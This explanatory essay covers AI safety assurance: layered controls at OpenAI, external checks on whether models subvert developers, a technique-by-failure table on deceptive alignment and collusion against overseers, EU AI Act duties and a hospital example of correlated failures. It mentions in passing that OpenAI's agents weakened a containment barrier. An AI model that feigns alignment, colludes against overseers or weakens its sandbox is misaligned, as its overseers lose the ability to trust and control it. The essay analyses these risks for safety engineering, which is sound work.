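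By November, OpenAI was judging whether the combined protections were sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, which is better than approving each protection separately. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls after release. A safety case that depends on a sealed sandbox therefore doesn't apply to a product without one. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment, so OpenAI needs a further argument at each later stage.

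OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model in July revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

Outside assessors will now examine part of the argument. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will check four claims:

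- Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't provoke subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An analyst shouldn't count these four claims as separate support. If the last claim is false, clean results on the two before it are much weaker evidence, because the assessors could have missed the subversion they were looking for.

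### How far alignment techniques share failures

The alignment layer usually combines several techniques, and a developer might hope that one works where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that if ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always coincide.

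They then took seven real or proposed techniques and asked whether each was prone to seven conditions that might defeat it:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive or limiting that developers won't use it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
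- **Spread:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- **Judging:** assessing a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
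| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique is prone to the condition. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts patterns of activity inside the model. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and their combined work is then used to train a stronger one.

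Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning about how each technique works, with support from earlier research. For example, they consider AI feedback prone to collusion because the model giving the feedback could cooperate with the model in training. They think human feedback isn't, because no small group of raters has much influence.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback shares five of them. These three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but a developer that combines them may get much less protection than one would expect from three layers. Scientist AI and representation engineering have no weakness in common, but Scientist AI would probably produce less capable systems for the foreseeable future, and nobody yet knows whether it can be combined with current training methods. Dung and Mai see more immediate promise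 in combining debate with representation engineering, whose only shared weakness in the table is generalisation.

The table's entries are judgments rather than measurements, and some are open to dispute. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not susceptible to deception or collusion, but the text says that the AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting these would raise the technique's weaknesses from two to four.

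A bigger limitation is that "Yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose two techniques fail only if a model becomes deceptive early, which has probability q. In that case they fail with probabilities a and b, independently of each other. Their separate failure probabilities are q × a and q × b, and they fail together with probability q × a × b, so the dependence multiplier is

M = (q × a × b) / (q × a × q × b) = 1/q

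M is 2 if early deception has a probability of 1 in 2, and 100 if it has a probability of 1 in 100. The table's entries would be identical in both cases, so nobody can use them to correct a product of failure rates. They are more useful for choosing which combinations to test. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, so a developer can't use the table to determine whether alignment and containment fail together.

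### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the two parts of the safety argument *upstream* and *downstream*. Upstream safety concerns the general model, including what it can do and what safeguards its developer adds. Downstream safety concerns a product in the setting where it is used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

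Upstream results are hard to interpret without that context. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while AI developers sometimes report that tens of per cent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues note that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for, even if it looks far too high.

Engineers have tried to assess components separately before. The car standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context" before knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that one carmaker might fit to every wheel and another only to the rear axle. The supplier had to consider every possible arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing an actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than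 a motor.

They still think upstream work can help. A developer could list the general ways its model goes wrong, and a product maker could work out what each would mean in its own product. If a model does worse on scenes unlike its training data, for instance, the maker of a self-driving car would ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in a way that affects safety. They also sketch a modular safety case, with separate arguments for the general model, the version adapted to a purpose, and the wider system. The modules help organise the evidence, but somebody still has to look for causes that affect more than one module.

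McDermid and colleagues are most doubtful about the *deference* argument, in which developers rely on an AI adviser's judgement that another AI is safe. They consider it especially prone to failures shared by both AIs unless the adviser is a different model trained on different data.

### How EU law divides the work

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns the upstream and downstream work to different parties. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system in its own work.

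| Party | Main safety duties | What it has to tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; if the model poses systemic risk, also test it and reduce that risk | Tells companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks in the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep monitoring after sale | Tells deployers how accurate the system is and what is known to affect its accuracy |
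| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation | Tells the system's provider about risks and serious incidents |

Companies organise their procedures around these categories. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic-risk process to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use.

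The Act's closest requirement to P(F given C) is in Article 13, which says a high-risk system's instructions must mention known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. The Act also sets a minimum list of information that a general-purpose model's provider must give the companies building on it. The list includes intended tasks, input formats and training data, but not failure rates in particular conditions. A system provider that needs those rates would have to measure them or negotiate for them.

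The duties also start at different times. Those on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which can include medical devices. The Act already requires the model's provider to give information to the system's provider, but it won't require deployers to report back until the high-risk duties apply. Medical-device law has its own rules on reporting incidents.

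### A model update in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that drafts a list of medicines for each patient going home. A software company built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, and a doctor checks every draft. A model failure is a wrong entry in the list, and the context hazard is a doctor who would miss it. Suppose also that a tenth of patients have long, complicated records, and that doctors miss 40% of the errors in these patients' drafts but only 5% in the rest.

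The model's developer then releases an update that halves the average error rate.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary records | 2% | 0.5% |
| Error rate, long records | 2% | 5.5% |
| Average error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Errors that doctors correct, per 10,000 patients | 183 | 76 |
| Errors that doctors miss, per 10,000 patients | 17 | 24 |

Before the update, the error rate was the same for both kinds of record, so M was 1. Afterwards, the errors were concentrated in the records that doctors find hardest to check, and M was about 2.9. Missed errors rose by more than 40%, although multiplying the new average error rate by doctors' average miss rate of 8.5% would have predicted a fall to between 8 and 9 per 10,000.

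The developer could notice that the new model does worse on long documents if it tested for this, but it doesn't know how well doctors check them. The hospital is better placed to study the doctors, but its most convenient statistic, total corrections, falls by almost 60%, which misleadingly looks like a large improvement. If the hospital counted corrections on long records separately, it would see them rise from 12 to 33 per 10,000 patients and could suspect that errors had shifted to those records.

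The software company is probably best placed to detect the dependence, since it can run both versions of the model on the same records. It would need about 460 long records for each version to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 5.5% one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the change. Detecting the rise in missed errors at the hospital would take around 60,000 patients before the update and as many after it, even if the hospital rechecked every list. But the software company needs the developer to announce the update and the hospital to share how often its doctors miss errors in each kind of record.

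### Building a separation and checking it

Many engineers would respond to the hospital example by making the check less sensitive to the difficulty that causes the model to fail. Ordinary software could compare each draft with the pharmacy's records and block any list that doesn't match. It wouldn't tire on long records, and it would work the same way after a model update. Each company could then guarantee its own part. The developer would state how often the model fails under listed conditions, the software company would keep the tool within those conditions, and both could test their claims. It's hard to see how one model could serve thousands of products without this division, since nobody can repeat the whole analysis for each product.

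But the guarantee covers only the conditions someone thought to list. If record length isn't among them, every company can keep its promise while more errors reach patients. The pharmacy's records may also be wrong about a patient, particularly one with a long history of treatment elsewhere. And an agent that can act on its surroundings might weaken the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did. A check before deployment wouldn't necessarily reveal any of these problems.

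### Assuming complete overlap

A more cautious analyst would use the upper bound from the first section instead of trying to prove independence, and would require the lower of the two separate rates to be acceptable. In the hospital, this means assuming that doctors miss every error the model makes. Anthropic's cap on damage also holds however the failures are distributed. If an update moves the model's errors from one kind of record to another, a measured multiplier has to be recalculated, but neither bound does as long as the overall failure rate and the cap stay the same.

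After the update, this cautious assumption gives 100 missed errors per 10,000 patients, about four times the true figure. A hospital might reject the tool on that basis, even if doctors writing the lists by hand would make more mistakes. Anthropic makes a similar point about agents that can do the work of a whole team, which need access to be useful and whose significant benefits are lost if they go unused. The bound also holds only if the rate or cap behind it is accurate, and a more capable model can make either out of date.

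### Analysing the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety emerges from how the parts of a system interact, so a component can't be safe by itself. She also argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Heidy Khlaaf applies this tradition to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) and argues that an assessment should begin by defining the conditions in which a system will operate.

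Leveson's method, *system-theoretic process analysis*, starts from the harm instead of a list of component failures. For the hospital, the analyst would take these steps:

1. Name the loss to prevent, such as a patient taking the wrong medicine, and the conditions that could lead to it.
2. Draw who controls what and what information they get back, including the doctors, the hospital's managers and both companies.
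3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe: someone might omit it, take it when they shouldn't, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.
4. Look for the reasons why someone might act that way.

The second step would probably reveal a danger that the table of error rates leaves out. When the managers see corrections fall by almost 60%, they may give doctors less time to check each draft. If that made doctors miss 50% more errors, the number reaching patients would rise from 24 to 36 per 10,000. The model would have helped create this hazard without any further change in its error rate. An analyst who studied only the model, or only the doctors, would have no reason to look for it.

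The best objection is practical. McDermid and colleagues, who also want to analyse risk in context, concede that engineers do most classical safety analysis by hand and can't keep up with the number of AI applications or the pace of change. The method also identifies ways to cause harm but doesn't estimate how probable they are, so a hospital would still need measurements to decide whether 24 missed errors are acceptable. The hospital also can't inspect the developer's training process, so it has to rely on someone else's description of the model, probably written before anyone knew that doctors would use it to check medicines.
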